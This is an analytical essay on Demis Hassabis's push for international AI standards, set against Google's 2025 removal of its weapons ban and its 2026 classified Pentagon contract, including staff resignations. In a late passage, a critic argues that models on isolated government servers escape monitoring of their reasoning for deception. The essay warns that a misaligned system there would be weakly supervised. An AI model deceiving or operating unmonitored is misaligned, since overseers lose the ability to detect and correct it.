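Burnham had spoken to Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, two days before the hearing. On 1 December Hassabis backed Burnham's statement in a post on X. He called AI governance very important, said that human oversight and "dynamic" safety and security standards were essential, and looked forward to working with governments, according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). The word "dynamic" fits his wish for tests that change every few months. His post endorsed Burnham's general direction but did not commit him or Google to any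 particular text.

The compact is closer than Hassabis's own American plan to the international minimum standards he has long asked for. The G20 includes both the US and China, and neither would have to accept the other's regulator. But the G20 cannot compel its members, and the November 2027 summit is only two months before the end of Hassabis's 18-month period. Burnham himself said the world could not wait until the summit to act.

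Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Brown had the advantage of acting after a crisis, but Burnham is asking governments to act before the worst harm occurs, as the US and China compete for the lead.

Krasodomski (2026) wrote in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both the US and China on board. The compact would be easier for Washington to accept if it created no new international body and let each country's existing institutes do the checking. That would respect the American request to the G20, but it might still conflict with Trump's view that AI needs no guardrails other than himself.

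If the US or China refused, the remaining members could still use the method Hassabis proposed for America and make independent testing a condition of entry to their markets. Most of them have no frontier labs, but they have many of the customers that American and Chinese labs want, so together they could put pressure on developers in both countries. They would risk losing access to the best models if the developers or the US government refused to accept the condition, and they would have no more power than the US over an open-weight model that anyone can download.

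## Does Google's military work conflict with his call for cooperation?

On 4 February 2025, about a year and a half before he proposed the Standards Body, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *Responsible AI* on Google's blog with the Google executive James Manyika. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments that share those values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

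They also announced that Google had rewritten its AI Principles, the rules it publishes for its own use of AI. In the original 2018 version, under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to build or supply AI for weapons mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026 over its work for the Pentagon, quotes both promises in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

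The new version has no list of forbidden uses. Google now commits to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assessing whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also considers whether a customer wants something custom-built or a general-purpose product that is already widely available. The 2018 text had a similar balancing test for technology that might cause harm, but it ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Since the 2025 change, an employee who objects to a weapons project has to argue that its risks are too great, rather than just cite the ban.

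### Earlier promises

Hassabis had once obtained a stricter rule than the one Google dropped. He has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The quotation appears in Turner's shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. According to TIME, Hassabis himself insisted on this clause, and it disappeared over several corporate restructurings.

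Google adopted its own prohibitions after a staff revolt in 2018. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google said it would not pursue follow-on work and published its first AI Principles the same year. According to Turner, those principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion government contract.

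Also in 2018, Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founders and the company itself signed a public pledge not to take part in or support making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

The protests resumed before the 2025 rewrite. In 2024 DeepMind employees asked the company to review how military clients used its technology and to set up a new governance body, but Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

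### Hassabis's reasons

About a week after publishing the new principles, Hassabis defended them in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. But he said the world had changed. Chinese, Western and open-weight language models were now widely available, so Google and a few others no longer controlled who had the technology. He also thought that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially capable. His examples were defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, where research might push defence ahead of offence. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, although he noted that some countries were building them.

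In April 2025 Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI, which takes computing power that only a few companies own. Hassabis said no. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, explaining that they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

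Hassabis expressed the same view at a staff meeting in January 2026. He said he was comfortable with Google's position and saw good reason to help elected governments with work such as cyber defence and biosecurity, according to a Business Insider report summarised by TechSpot.

His point about availability applies poorly to the best models. He estimated that open-weight models still trailed them, and a military that could do everything it wanted with a free model would have little reason to buy Google's. The Pentagon's ability to buy a comparable model from one of Google's rivals, which it showed in 2026, is more relevant.

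### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

According to Turner, a January 2026 Pentagon memo gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

Google signed a deal on Monday 27 April to allow its AI in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with Google and seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The other seven were OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's *Classified Networks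 AI Agreements* presented the deals as a step towards making the US military "an AI-first fighting force".

Most of what is known about the terms of Google's contract comes from reporting by The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

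Turner considers the "should not" clause non-binding. Even a binding version would permit an autonomous weapon if the Pentagon thought its human oversight appropriate.

In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security and listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as areas where it applied its expertise. Few people would object to those uses, but The Jerusalem Post noted that the military also uses classified networks for mission planning and weapons targeting.

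### Protests and resignations

By Turner's count, more than 600 employees signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that only a complete refusal would guarantee that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers had lost much of the leverage they had during the Maven dispute.

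In May two unions asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's British staff, around 1,000 people in London. A spokesperson told Fortune that the request was at an early stage and that the company valued constructive dialogue with employees.

Turner had tried to change the contract before Google signed it. By his account, he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal on 1 April for contract language and an internal review body to advise on military deals. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. The senior staff passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months, and he never got one from the senior staff. Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. In his account, Hassabis did not dismiss the idea, but nothing suggests that he pressed for an answer.

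Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security at Google, also resigned, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed the 2018 pledge, left in August, but no public information links his departure to the contract, according to a later note in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

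Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's contracts with both the US and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said the technology made it easier to escalate the brutality of war. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate for military and classified uses of AI, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its models. Google replied that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI Principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff can raise concerns safely, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report.

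### Did Hassabis break his word?

*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on his July essay, contrasts the Pentagon contract with the condition Hassabis set in 2014 and calls the result "a cautionary tale". Hassabis can answer that the condition was a term of a sale that restrained Google at DeepMind's request, so he was entitled to stop insisting on it once he thought the world had become more dangerous. People may reasonably revise a rule they made in different circumstances, and he has explained his reasons in public.

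But if he revised the rule, something changed. Google's responsibility report for 2026 describes the AI Principles as something "we updated last year" (Google (2026)). His statement that nothing had changed is true only of the balancing test, and it leaves out the prohibitions, whose removal he and Manyika had just announced. Turner argues that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is no principle at all, because people adopt principles so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. This is too strong, since a company that honestly applied a demanding test would turn down some work. But Google can't weigh the harms of a classified operation if nobody tells it about the operation.

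The 2018 pledge is a more serious matter for Hassabis personally, because he signed it and has never publicly withdrawn it. It covers only lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Google sells the Pentagon a general-purpose model under a contract that discourages the use of such weapons without human control. Google has also withdrawn from at least one project close to what the pledge covers. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling drone swarms by voice, after advancing in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, refer to an internal ethics review.

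The evidence does not show that Hassabis broke the pledge, because no public report establishes that the Pentagon has used Google's AI in an autonomous weapon. But he cannot easily tell whether he is keeping it, since an ethics review can stop a project that is openly about drones but not a use the customer never mentions. Turner thinks people who signed the pledge should explain how staying at Google fits it, say that they no longer hold to it, or leave. Hassabis does not appear to have done any of these.

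Hassabis's case for staying at Google is that he can influence it from inside. He told Mallaby, his biographer, that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust. After Pichai refused to let DeepMind become semi-independent, he decided to build trust and keep a say in Google's decisions. Turner objects that this influence did not produce a single binding restriction in the Pentagon contract. Outsiders can't know what Hassabis may have prevented, which is a weakness of the arrangement as well as a defence of it. He wants independent examiners to check what companies do with frontier models, but for military sales he has publicly relied on Google's internal committees.

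### Does supplying one army make agreement with its rival harder?

In the week he defended the new principles, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AGI had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". Google's military work adds to that competition. It also gives China a reason to distrust the planned Standards Authority, since two of the three companies trying to set it up, Google and OpenAI, supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Chinese specialists are following these contracts. In June, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of them, *Drawing the Line* (2026).

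Rivals can still agree on limits. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972, while the US was at war with Soviet-backed North Vietnam, it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit strategic missiles. Neither side stopped arming itself before these agreements, and having weapons to limit gave each more to bargain with. The US and China have also made a small start on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

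These precedents show that Google's contracts don't rule out an agreement between governments. They support Hassabis's own role less well, because the companies that built American missiles did not also propose the organisation that would inspect Soviet missiles.

Google's contract probably has little effect on the US–China rivalry. The Pentagon has seven other suppliers on the list, so it would have had frontier AI without Google. Turner concedes that Musk's xAI would have supplied its models anyway. But every supplier can make this argument, and if they all do, none will refuse. This is the prisoners' dilemma Hassabis has described in the race to build AGI. Turner thinks an earlier show of independence might have let Google form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic.

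Hassabis could also argue that safety standards need not cover military use. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A US–Chinese agreement could include the same exemption and still reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists, who would not be using classified models.

A military exemption would weaken protection against loss of control more. Turner points out that developers look for signs of deception in a model's written reasoning. Google describes the Pentagon's access as an API, a software interface that normally lets a provider see requests. Turner suspects that the models actually run on isolated government servers that Google cannot monitor, where the military may have no trained staff to read the reasoning. He infers this from how classified networks usually work, not from knowledge of the installation. If he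 is right, a misaligned system would be weakly supervised while having access to powerful officials and infrastructure. Testing the commercial version beforehand would only partly help, because the Pentagon can have Google adjust the safety settings.

Loss of control may be the easiest military danger for the US and China to discuss, because neither army wants weapons it can't control. If the two governments ever tested their own public models against a shared list of dangers, they could later test military systems the same way, although verification would be even harder.

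### What if a democratic government misuses AI?

Hassabis and Manyika named values that should guide democracies, but they did not say what Google would do if an elected government violated them. Turner's campaign began with such a case. In January 2026 officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He also pointed to American strikes off the coast of Venezuela, which the Pentagon considered lawful. By his count, the strikes had killed 215 people by late June.

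A contract for "any lawful government purpose" is a weak safeguard in such cases because the government is the first to judge what is lawful. Turner notes that legislators wrote surveillance law without AI in mind. Officials may be able to collect large amounts of data legally, then use a model to infer the political views of people no investigator would have had time to study. Axios reported in April that Congress had not passed its own limits on military AI.

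Hassabis can fairly reply that elected governments, unlike technology executives, answer to voters, legislatures and courts. If Google could veto a military operation, a company would be making decisions about war. Courts can restrain governments, as they did in Anthropic's case. Turner reports that a judge called the Pentagon's designation of the company illegal retaliation.

This is a good argument against letting companies command soldiers, but a supplier can decline a type of work without commanding anyone. The argument also relies on checks that secrecy weakens, since voters and most judges never learn how the military uses AI on a classified network.

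Turner proposed a narrower arrangement. Google would have permitted missile defence and logistics but required human control over each use of force. It would also have barred using its AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. If Congress passed substantial laws on these uses, Google could have dropped its own restrictions, which partly answers the worry that companies would overrule elected lawmakers. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have refused these terms. Google could then have walked away, at the risk of being treated as Anthropic was.

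Hassabis publicly gave two reasons for the work, cyber defence and biosecurity. Neither requires a contract that allows any lawful use. He could say that the Pentagon offered nothing narrower, but then government pressure would explain the broad terms better than the defence of democratic values does.

International minimum standards could limit how elected governments use AI, which the word "democracies" does not do, because the standards would apply to them as well as to authoritarian governments. But the standards could not provide that limit if the countries negotiating them exempted military and national-security uses to get the United States and China to sign.
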